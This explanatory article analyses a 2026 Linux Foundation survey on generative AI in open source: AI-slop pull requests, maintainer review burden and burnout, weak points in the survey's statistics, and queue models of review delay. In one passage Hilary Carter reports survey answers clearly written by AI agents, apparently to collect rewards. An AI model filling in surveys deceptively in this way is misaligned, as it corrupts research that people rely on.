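# Maintainer review burden and burnout in the Linux Foundation's October 2026 survey on generative AI

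## What was the survey, and what does a maintainer do?

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy, change and share. Volunteers write much of it, alongside programmers paid by their employers to contribute, and they coordinate mostly online. Many of them now write code with generative AI, which produces text or code from a written request. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, surveyed 234 people who work on such software about this change and published the results on 20 October 2026 as *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. Respondents estimated AI's time savings at 19% to 52%, depending on the task, and said that about one in four code changes submitted to their projects was low-quality "AI slop".

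Two of the survey's findings apply only to large projects, defined here as those with more than 50 contributors. In these projects, 69% of maintainers reported a growing number of contributions. The share among all maintainers was 59%, according to the Linux Foundation's press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. Maintainers of large projects also ranked burnout as their top concern. Those of smaller projects still worry most about code quality, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* for the security news site Help Net Security.

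### From pull request to merged code

Suppose someone using a free program for resizing photographs finds that it crashes whenever a file name contains an accented letter. She copies the project's source code, fixes the faulty line and submits the change through a site such as GitHub, with a short explanation of the problem. Programmers call this proposed change a pull request. Anyone who submits work to a project is a contributor, but contributors usually cannot add their own changes to the program. The project's maintainers decide whether to accept or reject them, and a small project may have only one maintainer.

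On many projects, a server first builds the program with the new line and runs the project's tests, so the contributor can see any failure before a maintainer looks. The pull request then waits for a maintainer, who reads the explanation, the changed line and often much of the surrounding code, because a one-line fix can look correct by itself and still be wrong for the program. For example, the same crash might also occur with folder names, or the new line might hide the error and save a damaged photograph. The maintainer asks a question or requests another test, the contributor revises, and the maintainer reads it all again. The maintainer then either merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the program that everybody downloads, or closes it unmerged.

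If a pull request waits twelve days and takes forty minutes to read, its review cycle is twelve days and its review effort is forty minutes. A long cycle may mean that the pull request was hard to read, or just that a maintainer was on holiday. Review burden is the effort that all incoming pull requests require, relative to the time the maintainers have. Forty minutes is a small burden for a team paid to do reviews, but it takes up most of the free time of a volunteer who has one hour in the evening.

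Zorz says a human has to read every pull request, and in practice that is about right, although a maintainer can technically merge one without reading it. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and they can't show whether the project wants a feature or whether new code repeats something that already exists. AI tools can take over part of the reading. Three in four maintainers in the survey use them to vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors of logic, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust the summary.

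The stronger reason to read a contribution is that the maintainers have to look after it once it is merged. The contributor has no further obligation to the project and may never come back. If the fix for accented letters turns out a year later to break the program on older computers, users will report the fault to the project, and the maintainers will have to find it in code that none of them wrote. Every later change has to work alongside that code. Removing it can do more harm than keeping it, because other people's software may depend on it by then. The responsibility is practical rather than legal, since open source licences commonly disclaim any warranty and a volunteer can quit, but those who stay may have to maintain the code for years. Slides from a talk on Stormy's Corner quote an anonymous maintainer who has "debts, a full-time job, a young family" and has already put thousands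 of hours into a project.

Accepting a pull request therefore means taking on its upkeep, so maintainers have good reason to turn some down. Jason Brooks and Brian Proffitt, two managers at the software company Red Hat, discuss this in *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), an interview by the industry analyst firm RedMonk. Brooks argues that writing code may now take almost no effort, but getting another person to accept it still takes a lot. Before AI, according to a RedMonk article on maintainers and AI slop, the work of contributing kept out most people who were not serious. A convincing pull request is now even weaker evidence that its sender understood the code than it used to be.

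### What counts as AI slop

Writers define "AI slop" differently, and the differences affect the numbers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) uses the term for generated pull requests of low quality and low value, and studies the ones that maintainers flagged. Hilary Carter, who heads research at the Linux Foundation, writes of low-quality, AI-generated submissions, the usual meaning of the term, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post with the same title as the survey report. The foundation's press release equates slop with low-quality pull requests. Zorz, describing the same survey result, writes "low quality or AI-generated".

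Because of that "or", a careful fix written with an AI tool is slop under Zorz's wording but not under Carter's. A careless fix typed by hand is slop under Zorz's wording, and also under the press release's wording taken by itself. So a maintainer who says "a quarter of what we get" could mean a quarter by any of three different definitions.

Even with one agreed definition, maintainers would have to guess. They seldom know how code was written, because many contributors don't disclose that they used AI. About one in five contributors in the survey never mention it. Vanderose found that maintainers closed or marked most slop pull requests without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from a failed build, which anyone can check, to a remark that the code looked like AI. Maintainers read code every day, so the second kind of judgement may well be right most of the time, but nobody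 can audit it.

### Who made the survey

The study comes from Linux Foundation Research, a unit the foundation set up in 2021. Sam Boysel, a data scientist at the foundation, is the lead author, and Anni Lai of the group Generative AI Commons is the co-author. Brian Proffitt, the Red Hat manager who spoke to RedMonk, wrote the foreword. Red Hat sponsored the work, with further support from the technology company Futurewei and two organisations close to the foundation: OpenSSF, its project for open source software security, and LF AI & Data. The release coincided with All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, where Boysel and Proffitt discussed the findings on a panel with Carter.

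The questionnaire was open to contributors and maintainers, whether or not they used AI. Its welcome page, the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, estimated that it would take 15 to 20 minutes and offered it in English, simplified Chinese and Japanese. Anyone who finished received a discount code for one of the foundation's online courses or certification exams. The survey did not ask for names or anything that could identify an employer. According to Rudra (2026), the foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media channels, and partners including Red Hat passed on the invitation. Rudra's article for the Linux news site It's FOSS, *Red Hat Funded a Report*, gives the fullest press account of the method.

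The dates of the fieldwork can only be inferred. Respondents most likely answered in 2026, since the release was on 20 October that year and the discount applied to courses they registered for before 31 October. Carter told the technology channel TFiR at a conference in Minneapolis, some time after her unit's fifth anniversary in March 2026, that results on generative AI and open source development were still to come. She was apparently referring to this study.

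### How many people stand behind each number

The survey had 234 participants, but that is the wrong denominator for most of the findings about maintainers. Rudra reports that 119 respondents answered the question on AI policies and that the estimate of slop comes from 111, each about half the sample. If only maintainers saw those two questions, which would make sense given their content, then roughly half of the participants were maintainers. Maintainers and contributors are also hard to separate, because the foundation invited each "contributor and/or maintainer" and many people are both.

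Some of the survey's percentages represent only a few people. Of the 119 people who answered the question on AI policy, 35% (about 42 people) said their project formally permits AI use, 32% (about 38) had no policy and no plans for one, 23% (about 27) planned to write one, and 10% (about 12) said their project bans AI contributions. If six of those 12 had answered differently, the share of bans would have halved.

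Statisticians express this kind of chance variation as a margin of error. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.35 and n = 119, the margin is about 8.6 percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with a true value anywhere from 26% to 44%. The margin must be wider for maintainers of large projects than for maintainers as a whole, because there are fewer of them. If there were 50, for illustration, the 69% who reported more contributions would have a margin of about 13 points. These calculations assume a random sample, which the survey did not have. The formula accounts only for chance variation in sampling, so the real uncertainty is larger.

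Another problem with the slop figure is that it is an estimate by 111 people, as Rudra points out, and not a count of pull requests. If the 25% is a plain average of their answers, each answer counts equally, however many pull requests the project receives. Suppose one project receives 10 pull requests a month, of which 10% are slop, and another receives 1,000, of which 40% are slop. Averaging the two maintainers' answers gives 25%, but pooling the pull requests gives almost 40%. If the project sizes were reversed, pooling would give about 10%. The foundation's own page for the report leaves out the word "estimated" and states that one in four incoming pull requests are slop, which 111 people's estimates cannot establish.

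### Who answered, and who paid

People chose whether to take part, and the direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. Maintainers overwhelmed by bad submissions have the most to complain about but the least time for a 20-minute questionnaire. The Linux Foundation opened its invitation with the statement that generative AI "is transforming open source software development", which may have put off programmers who had seen no such change. Recruiting through foundation newsletters and Red Hat's channels probably favours people close to company-backed projects over those who look after a small library alone and follow neither organisation. Offering a course discount also favours people who want courses.

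Two results suggest self-selection, or a similar bias, among the contributors who responded. Six in ten said that they review AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to submitting it unchecked. Yet maintainers in the same survey classed a quarter of incoming pull requests as slop. The people who send slop may not have answered the survey, or a few contributors may send a great deal of it. Some respondents may also have overstated how carefully they check their code. In any of these cases, the contributors' answers are not a reliable measure of the quality of the pull requests maintainers receive.

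Anonymity lets maintainers complain about their own communities without fear, but it also makes it hard to confirm that a respondent maintains anything, or to notice that three respondents come from the same project. Carter told TFiR that her unit now receives survey answers that are clearly the work of AI agents, whereas the earlier problem was people gaming a survey for the gift card. She was talking about the unit's surveys in general, so her remarks aren't evidence that agents answered this one, although it is the kind she was worried about, an online questionnaire with a reward at the end. She also said that her respondents come mostly from Asia, Europe and North America, and that the team uses AI to translate its surveys and has people check the translations because they still contain many errors.

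The survey is still useful, because an opt-in sample can show that a problem exists and what it looks like to the people who have it. Comparisons within the sample, such as between large and small projects, are more reliable than the raw percentages, because a bias that inflates all groups' complaints equally doesn't change the gap between them. These comparisons are misleading if the groups had different reasons for answering, which they might have, since a large project with paid staff can more easily spare someone to fill in a questionnaire.

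Sponsorship is a reason for suspicion because a sponsor can influence which questions a survey asks, which mailing lists carry the invitation and which result makes the headline, though it gives no reason to think that anybody altered the answers. Red Hat sells AI products to businesses and depends on open source projects whose maintainers have to keep working on them, so it has reasons to want people to hear both that AI saves time and that maintainers need help. The press release's headline includes both points. On the day of the release, Red Hat also published its own account, *Building AI the open source way* (Proffitt, 2026), which discusses productivity gains alongside maintainer burnout and calls for transparent AI governance.

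The report is closest to its sponsor's views in its recommendations. In September 2026, a month before the release, Proffitt's teams were already adding forms to open source projects to ask contributors whether AI wrote a change and, if so, what the prompt was. The report then called for written policies and disclosure. That may be good advice, but Red Hat and the survey are not independent sources of support for it. Corporate sponsorship is routine for the unit. The Linux Foundation's research list includes many reports with corporate partners, and Red Hat and Futurewei also sponsored its 2026 study of commercial open source.

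Outsiders could address several of these doubts by analyzing the individual answers themselves. The welcome page promised respondents that the foundation would make the dataset public, and the report's page links to the foundation's collection on Zenodo, a repository for research data. With the individual answers, anyone can count the maintainers of large projects and check whether a few extreme guesses pull up the slop average, though they can't determine who didn't take the survey.

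### One moment in a fast year

The survey was conducted only once, so maintainers who say that contributions have grown since generative AI took off are comparing the present with a memory that may be three years old. Vanderose found that the volume of pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, so the same people could also have answered rather differently that spring than in September. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, said in 2025 that the project was overwhelmed by slop in its security reports. By April 2026, as Zorz recounts, he said that the slop had stopped arriving.

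Because the survey was a single round, it also can't show whether slop causes burnout. Maintainers of large projects gave higher estimates of slop and also put burnout first, which the foundation's page for the report describes as slop "driving" burnout to the top of the list. But large projects differ from small ones in many other ways, including the number of users who expect something from them, and their maintainers may have been tired before the first AI-written pull request arrived. To separate the effect of slop from these other differences, someone would have to ask the same maintainers the same questions again as the amount of slop in their queues changes.

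## Does AI slop fall hardest on the largest projects?

In the Linux Foundation's survey, maintainers of large projects estimated that on average 31% of incoming pull requests were slop, compared with 25% across all projects. They were also more likely to say that contributions had grown since the rise of generative AI (69% against 59%). These figures describe what projects receive, but the burden on maintainers also depends on how much time they have, and by that measure some small projects are probably worse off.

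These figures don't separate the very largest projects from other large ones, because the "large" group starts at 51 contributors. A project with 60 occasional contributors is in the same group as the Linux kernel, which has thousands. The data therefore don't fully support Zorz's headline about "the biggest open-source projects".

### How big is the gap?

The published comparison is between large projects and all projects, including the large ones, so the gap between large and smaller projects must be wider than the published one. If A is the figure for all projects, L is the figure for large projects, and w is the share of answers that came from large projects, then the figure for smaller projects is (A − wL)/(1 − w). The table gives this figure for two invented values of w.

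| | All projects | Large projects | Smaller projects, if w is one third | Smaller projects, if w is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers reporting more contributions | 59% | 69% | 54% | 49% |
| Average estimate of slop | 25% | 31% | 22% | 19% |

"Smaller" here covers everything from one-person libraries to projects with a team of fifty, so these figures can't show whether slop rises steadily with project size or jumps at some point.

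The groups are also small enough for chance to matter. If 120 maintainers answered the question about growth, 50 of them from large projects, the figure for smaller projects would be about 52%, 17 points below the figure for large ones. For two random samples, the 95% margin on a difference is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which here is also about 17 points. The slop gap is similarly uncertain. If 50 of the 111 estimates came from large projects and individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap and its margin would both be about 11 points. Large projects came out worse on both questions, and on longer reviews too, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the same people answered all three questions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be across separate studies.

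### What the 69% counts

The 69% is the share of maintainers who saw any growth. A project that went from 100 pull requests a month to 105 counts the same as one that went from 100 to 300. Zorz writes that large projects reported "the fastest growth in submissions", which doesn't follow from this percentage, because growth could be more common among large projects and still be slower. The figure also covers good contributions, so it includes maintainers who now get twice as many careful fixes.

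Some of the new pull requests may come from people who would once have reported a fault by filing an issue. Neil (2026), an open source maintainer, says in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that outsiders are now far more likely to send a pull request instead. If that is common, pull requests can rise while the number of people getting in touch stays the same. Maintainers still have more work, because they have to read code as well as understand the problem.

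### Where the 25% comes from

If the 25% is a plain average of the 111 estimates that Rudra mentions, a project with few pull requests counts as much as one with many. In an invented example, one project gets 1,000 pull requests a month, 40% of them slop, and another gets 50, 10% of them slop. The average of the two shares is 25%, but 38.6% of all the pull requests are slop. So if large projects get both more pull requests and a higher share of slop, and the maintainers' estimates are about right, slop makes up more than 25% of all the pull requests sent to these projects.

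The survey's estimates of AI slop are probably less reliable for large projects than for small ones, though it isn't obvious in which direction they err. In a small project one person sees every pull request, but maintainers of a large project usually see only part of the queue. Someone who sorts through newcomers' submissions will have met a lot of slop, while a colleague who reviews changes to the database code may have met almost none, and either could have filled in the questionnaire. Disclosures don't help much, since Vanderose found that contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop.

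The definition of slop can change the number more than the averaging does. If a project receives 100 pull requests, of which 30 involved AI, 20 are poor, and 12 are both, then slop is 12% under the phrase "low-quality, AI-generated submissions" in Hilary Carter's Linux Foundation post. Counting everything of low quality gives 20%. Zorz's "low quality or AI-generated" gives 38%, because it also includes the 18 sound pull requests that involved AI. The wording could also affect the gap between large and small projects, because popular projects received clumsy first attempts from newcomers long before generative AI, and a maintainer who had low quality in mind would count those.

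Other press reports presented the estimate as fact. Maldonado's *El 25% de los PR en el software libre son AI slop* (2026) states in its title that 25% of pull requests in free software are slop, and gives the sample as 234 responses, about twice the number behind the 25% figure. Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »* (2026) makes the same claim in French, although its opening lines refer only to submissions that are both AI-generated and of poor quality. Hale's *AI is helping coders save time* (2026) goes further, reporting "more slop content than ever before". A single survey has no earlier figure for comparison, and by Vanderose's count, the slop that maintainers flagged had peaked in May, five months before Hale's article.

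### Why large projects might attract more slop

Fame is the most obvious explanation. Carter writes of pressure on "larger, high-visibility repositories", and size and visibility usually go together. Neil describes how someone can now ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to list interesting open source projects, find problems in them and submit fixes. The sender need never have used the software. Such a list will probably favour projects that people write about a lot. But Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, many of them niche, reports in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that slop has increased there too. That still fits with fame making a difference, since Geerling reports a rise, not a level as high as a famous project's.

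A contribution to a famous project is also worth more to the person who sends it. Neil calls successful contributions "a kind of currency". GitHub puts contributors' pictures on a project's page, tells their followers what they did and charts their daily activity, and recruiters look at all this. One contributor Neil mentions had almost no activity on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before. Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing library tldraw, told LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, that he believes most of the slop sent to tldraw came from misguided students. He complains that universities and the people who assess job candidates haven't noticed that AI can now produce such contributions automatically.

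I expect a contribution to a well-known project to look better on a CV than one to an unknown project, but Neil and Ruiz each rely on what reached their own projects, and neither compares it with what reached a smaller one. Vanderose says maintainers rarely merge slop, so most of these attempts do little for a CV, though that may not discourage anyone when an attempt takes a minute.

Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws, give people a more direct reason to target a prominent project. Over six years, curl's programme paid $86,000 for 78 genuine flaws, about $1,100 each, according to *The Slopocalypse* by the newsletter writer acervoni (2026). In the first 21 days of 2026, the project received 20 AI-generated reports, none of which described a real vulnerability, and Daniel Stenberg closed the programme. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 had been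 legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). By April 2026 the slop reports had stopped. Ending the payments may have stopped them, but AI tools were also improving, and Stenberg said that curl was receiving more and more very good reports, nearly all of them made with AI's help.

But bounties explain little of the 31%, because they reward reports of flaws and the survey's estimate is about pull requests. Bounties could have added to the 69% if maintainers counted security reports as contributions.

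A better explanation for the higher share of slop is that large projects have more users and so get changes from more strangers, while maintainers often rely on knowing who sent a change. Suppose that 5% of pull requests from regular contributors are slop, and 50% of those from strangers. A project that gets a third of its pull requests from strangers will have 20% slop, and one that gets 58% from strangers will have 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap like the survey's can appear without anyone singling out large projects. The survey's measure of size makes this more likely, because a project can pass 50 contributors by accepting one-off changes from strangers.

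Maintainers of Godot, a popular open source game engine, now second-guess every pull request from a new contributor. According to acervoni, core maintainer Rémi Verschelde says they have to keep asking whether the author understood or tested the code.

Some of the growth in contributions would have happened without AI. If the survey sorted projects by their present size, a project that grew from 20 contributors in 2022 to 80 in 2026 counts as large and has almost certainly seen contributions rise, while one that shrank from 80 to 20 counts as small and has probably seen them fall. This sorting would produce a gap in growth even if nobody used AI. Popular projects also had far more to handle from the start. Axios cites an estimate that a popular project would get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, roughly a tenfold difference. Ordinary growth is therefore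 a good candidate for explaining the 69%, but it doesn't explain why a larger *share* of pull requests would be slop, unless most of the growth comes from newcomers.

### Why more reviewers don't clear the queue

Zorz remarks that large projects don't spread the extra work over more people, as one might expect. This is partly because the survey measures a project's size by its number of contributors, and most contributors can't merge anything. A project with 200 contributors may have five maintainers, and those five can't always cover for each other. If the only one who understands the graphics code is away, a graphics change has to wait, even if the others are free.

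A steady shortfall in review time also builds a backlog. Suppose a project has ten maintainers who can each spend four hours a week on reviews, or 40 hours in total. If 50 pull requests arrive each week and each takes 40 minutes to review, the work takes about 33 hours and the team keeps up. If arrivals rise by 30%, to 65 a week, the work takes about 43 hours, and the backlog grows by about five pull requests a week, or 260 a year. Godot had 4,681 open pull requests when acervoni wrote about it in spring 2026. Some of those must have been good changes that nobody had reviewed yet, so the number isn't a count of slop.

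Adding an eleventh maintainer would fix the hypothetical project only until submissions rose again. Each new maintainer adds one person's hours, while a single contributor with an AI tool can create work for a whole team. acervoni estimates that a pull request takes about sixty seconds to generate and an hour to review carefully. A footnote in the same essay gives a ratio of 12 to 1, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but even at 12 to 1, one person's free evening can create several days of reviewing. Work that arrives in bursts is even harder to share. Some projects now get hundreds of bug reports at once, Axios reports, and a maintainer may need two to eight hours for each. Two hundred reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or one to four full working weeks for each of ten people sharing them equally.

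New maintainers usually come from among a project's contributors, and slop also makes it harder to know which contributors to trust. Ruiz suspects that a minority of the accounts sending slop to tldraw are building up credibility for a supply chain attack, in which someone slips harmful code into a program that other software depends on. He calls this his "tin foil hat" theory, and he may be wrong about those accounts. But a project that grants merge rights quickly to get through its queue takes a real risk.

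### The case that small projects suffer more

Months before the Linux Foundation published its survey, acervoni argued in an essay that small projects were suffering the most. In acervoni's view, well-funded projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, can handle the pressure because they have paid maintainers and established procedures, but single-maintainer libraries and volunteer groups have nobody to spare. The essay cites a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, which found that about 60% of maintainers are unpaid.

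The main example is Jazzband, a cooperative that maintained 84 Python projects with more than 150 million combined downloads a month. In March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it would close, and blamed the flood of AI-generated spam for making its model "untenable". But Jazzband is an imperfect example of a small project. It had 3,135 members over its ten years, and anyone could join and get shared access to the code. AI spam would have made that openness dangerous at almost any size. Several of the essay's other cases, including curl and Godot, are well-known projects with many contributors, so they fit the survey's later ranking at least as well as they fit acervoni's argument.

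Still, the argument about slack is sound. The two invented projects above get 400 and 5 slop pull requests a month. If each takes 15 minutes to recognise and close, the large project loses 100 hours a month, or five hours per maintainer if 20 share the work. The small project's only maintainer loses an hour and a quarter. If employers give each of the large project's maintainers 40 hours a month for it, and the lone volunteer has four, slop takes about 13% of the paid maintainers' time and 31% of the volunteer's, although the volunteer's project has a quarter of the slop rate. But if the large project's maintainers are also volunteers, with eight hours a month each, slop takes 63% of their time, twice the lone volunteer's share.

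Paid time therefore matters at least as much as size, and a large project run mainly by volunteers may be in the worst position. Both accounts could then be partly right. The survey's large group probably includes overwhelmed volunteer projects as well as company-backed ones that are coping, and the group's 31% average doesn't show the difference between them.

Carter says that solo maintainers and small teams often save time with AI straight away, which is a reason to think small projects are better off. Someone who writes most of a project's code and reviews little of other people's has more to gain from a tool that speeds up writing. But this helps only those who use AI and still have a project. A volunteer who abandoned a small library because of slop had little reason to answer a survey for maintainers in 2026, and the foundation's newsletters were less likely to reach them. If small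 projects tend to close under conditions that large ones survive, the survey will make small projects look healthier than they are.

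## Why do reviews take longer if AI saves time?

Rudra reports that respondents who use AI estimated it cuts the time they spend writing code by an average of 52%. Zorz reports a saving of more than 40% for reviewing code. Of the six activities in the survey, discussing proposed changes had the smallest saving, at 19%, according to Goodtech. Yet 64% of the maintainers of large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer.

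These answers can all be true, because they probably rest on different comparisons. Someone who estimates a 40% saving is comparing a review with AI to the same review without it, while someone who says that reviews have become longer is comparing them with reviews from a few years ago, when different people sent different code. If the incoming code is now harder to judge, reviews can take longer than they did then, even though AI speeds up each one.

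It also isn't clear what "longer" means. Hilary Carter's Linux Foundation post refers to longer "review cycles". Rudra writes that reviews "now take longer", which could also mean that each review takes more effort. Review cycles can grow even when review effort falls. For example, a maintainer might spend 18 minutes on a pull request that would once have taken 30, but get to it a week later than before because so many other pull requests are waiting.

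Hard tasks are also part of the explanation. Zorz notes that the savings shrink as the work gets harder, and 21% of respondents said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Suppose a project gets 80 easy pull requests that take 15 minutes each and 20 hard ones that take 90 minutes each, for a total of 50 hours. If AI halves the time for the easy ones and saves nothing on the hard ones, the average saving per pull request is 40%, but the total falls only to 40 hours, a saving of 20%. A maintainer thinking of a typical review could honestly report the 40%.

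### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Writing a change by hand forces its author to do some of the checking. The contributor who fixed the crash with accented file names had to find the faulty line, work out why it failed and try her fix on a real photograph. With an AI tool, she could have described the crash in one sentence and got back a fix, a test and a well-written explanation within minutes, without reading any of the surrounding code. The maintainer would still have had the same questions about the fix. AI can help answer them, but the maintainer may be the first person to ask them.

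Maintainers could once dismiss many careless pull requests at a glance because they lacked a description or tests. AI tools now supply descriptions and tests for careless authors as well as careful ones. Carter writes that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first but lack architectural context (an understanding of how the parts of the program fit together), coherence or proper testing. For example, an AI-written fix might hide an error and save an empty file, and a test by the same tool might check only that the program no longer crashes. The test would pass, so the maintainer would have to read it closely or open the saved file to find the fault.

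Reviews also take longer when the maintainer asks a question the author can't answer. An author who chose to change the file name when the program saves a photograph, and not when it opens one, can usually explain why in a sentence. An author who doesn't understand the change may paste the question into the AI tool and send back whatever it produces. That might be a wrong answer, or a rewritten change that the maintainer has to read from the beginning. Each exchange adds work for the maintainer and lengthens the review while both sides wait for replies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by humans.

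Slop from strangers can't fully explain the longer reviews, because reviews also get longer inside companies, where author and reviewer are usually colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. Adopting AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks with little supervision, raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Review times also rose, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. The number of finished tasks showed no statistically significant increase, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Their method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike, which nobody can fully check. But because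 they used activity records, their result doesn't depend on people's memories of how long reviews used to take.

### What reviewers say they have to do

In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan published *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of people who review code in companies and in open source. To find respondents, they collected 516 public email addresses of reviewers from projects known to receive pull requests from AI agents, and 3,357 addresses of developers from other established projects. They also advertised on LinkedIn. They discarded 22 of the 261 responses, 21 of them because they were mostly blank, and analysed the remaining 239, which came from 31 countries. Nearly half of these respondents had reviewed more than 40 "AI-authored" pull requests, meaning ones where they believed AI had produced most of the change.

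Of the 239 respondents, 78% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About 61% said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem, though only 26% called them a major one.

The researchers also sorted written answers into themes. Of 195 usable answers on how communication had changed, 60% described asking contributors for evidence that the code worked, such as test results or a manual run. Having to reconstruct the purpose or context of a change came up in 38%. Of the 200 people who gave usable answers about which habits they had changed, 125 described deeper checks. One reviewer now runs AI-written changes personally, because they often pass the tests and then fail in unusual cases or rely on functions that don't exist. All of this adds work to each pull request, and a survey limited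 to AI's help with reviewing could miss it.

Respondents also rated how likely they would be to accept eight types of change without asking for more explanation, first if a human had written the change and then if AI had. In each case, the change had already passed the automated tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the types.

| Type of change | Written by a human | Written by AI |
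|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop was for refactoring, reorganising code without changing what the program does. Tests cover only some cases, so the reviewer has to trust that the author was careful or check a lot of code. For security-sensitive code, reviewers wanted an explanation from almost everyone. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and its wording put more emphasis on human explanation.

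Respondents also postpone reviews that look like a lot of work. In the survey, 65% said that a vague or generic AI-generated description made them more likely to defer or skip a pull request, and 51% said the same of very large pull requests that the author hadn't split up. About a third mentioned authors who hadn't replied to earlier comments, and 13% said they now review AI-authored pull requests last. Postponing a review lengthens the cycle, so reviews can take longer even if maintainers spend no more time on them.

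Most respondents objected less to AI than to authors who leave their own work undone. One complained of a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 61% described AI use as acceptable when the author visibly understood the change, could explain it and took responsibility for it. Some said that experienced developers who use AI submit very well-prepared pull requests. A professional response to feedback counted most in a newcomer's favour, with 82% rating it highly or extremely influential. Evidence of testing was close behind at 81%, while only 23% gave an active GitHub profile the same rating.

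Rahman and colleagues call the work that an author leaves for the reviewer "reviewability debt". A pull request has this debt if it looks complete but leaves unclear what it is for, how far it extends, whether anyone checked it or who will maintain it. The concept explains well how a pull request that was quick to write can take long to review, but the researchers inferred it from people's answers and did not measure the time it adds. They also mentioned low-effort AI submissions in their questions, which may have reminded people of bad experiences. The study is therefore better evidence of what the extra work is than of how much there is.

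### Less time per review, more hours in total

Total review effort can rise even if AI makes each review faster. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests a month and its maintainers spend 30 minutes on each, or 50 hours in all. Submissions then rise to 150, and 31% of them are slop, which is the average estimate for large projects. The volumes and times are invented. The table compares three assumptions about the time AI saves.

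| Assumption | Pull requests | Review effort |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 30 minutes each | 100 | 50 hours |
| AI saves 40% on every review | 150 | 45 hours |
| AI saves 40% on sound pull requests and nothing on slop | 150 | 54.3 hours |
| AI saves 40% on sound pull requests, and slop takes an hour each | 150 | 77.6 hours |

If every review takes 18 minutes instead of 30, maintainers spend five fewer hours on reviews than before AI. If AI saves no time on slop, 46.5 slop pull requests take 23.25 hours and 103.5 sound ones take 31.05 hours, for a total of 54.3 hours. (The half pull requests result from applying a percentage.) The last row represents polished slop that takes twice as long to recognise as an ordinary change takes to review. If the slop were obvious enough for maintainers to dismiss each piece in ten minutes, the total would be about 39 hours, less than before AI. The total therefore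 depends more on how long slop takes to recognise than on how much of it there is.

If AI saves 40% of the time on every review, the break-even point is 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67 times the old volume, so the project could receive 167 pull requests a month before its maintainers had to work longer than before. If AI saves nothing on the 31% of pull requests that are slop, the average saving falls to 27.6% and the break-even point to 1.38 times the old volume. The survey doesn't show how much submissions grew, so it can't show which projects have passed these points.

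A 52% cut in writing time would let contributors write about 2.1 times as much code in the same hours. (The Linux Foundation press release mentions a productivity boost of "up to 50%", which seems to be the time saved, not the extra output.) If contributors used all of the saved time to send more pull requests of the same size, the invented project would receive 208 a month. At 18 minutes each, they would take 62.5 hours to review. So a backlog could grow because AI speeds up writing more than reviewing, even if everyone's estimates were right and none of the new code were slop.

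Only three in four maintainers use AI to vet contributions. If the others do a quarter of the reviewing and save no time, the average saving drops from 40% to 30%, and the 150 pull requests would take 52.5 hours.

### Why a small increase can mean a long wait

Maintainers with enough hours to review every incoming pull request can still fall behind for a while, because pull requests arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, called M/M/1, gives an estimate of the delay. In this model, pull requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and one reviewer handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. Review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Each pull request needs one review, and nobody withdraws one. If λ pull requests arrive each week and the reviewer can handle μ, the average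 time from submission to decision is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, as long as λ is smaller than μ.

In another invented example, suppose the reviewer can handle 20 pull requests a week. The average cycle is 1.75 days if 16 arrive each week and 7 days if 19 arrive, so a 19% rise in submissions quadruples the cycle. The reviewer still spends the same time on each pull request. If that averages 30 minutes, the weekly effort rises only from 8 hours to 9.5.

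The wait grows so quickly because the reviewer has less spare time. With 16 arrivals a week, a fifth of the reviewing time is free, so they soon catch up after a busy few days. With 19, only a twentieth is free, and the effects of one busy week can last for many weeks. At 20 or above, the queue grows without limit. Extra rounds of review also use up spare time. If each round counts as a new arrival, 11.8% more rounds would turn 16 reviews a week into about 17.9, and the average wait for each would rise from 1.75 days to 3.3.

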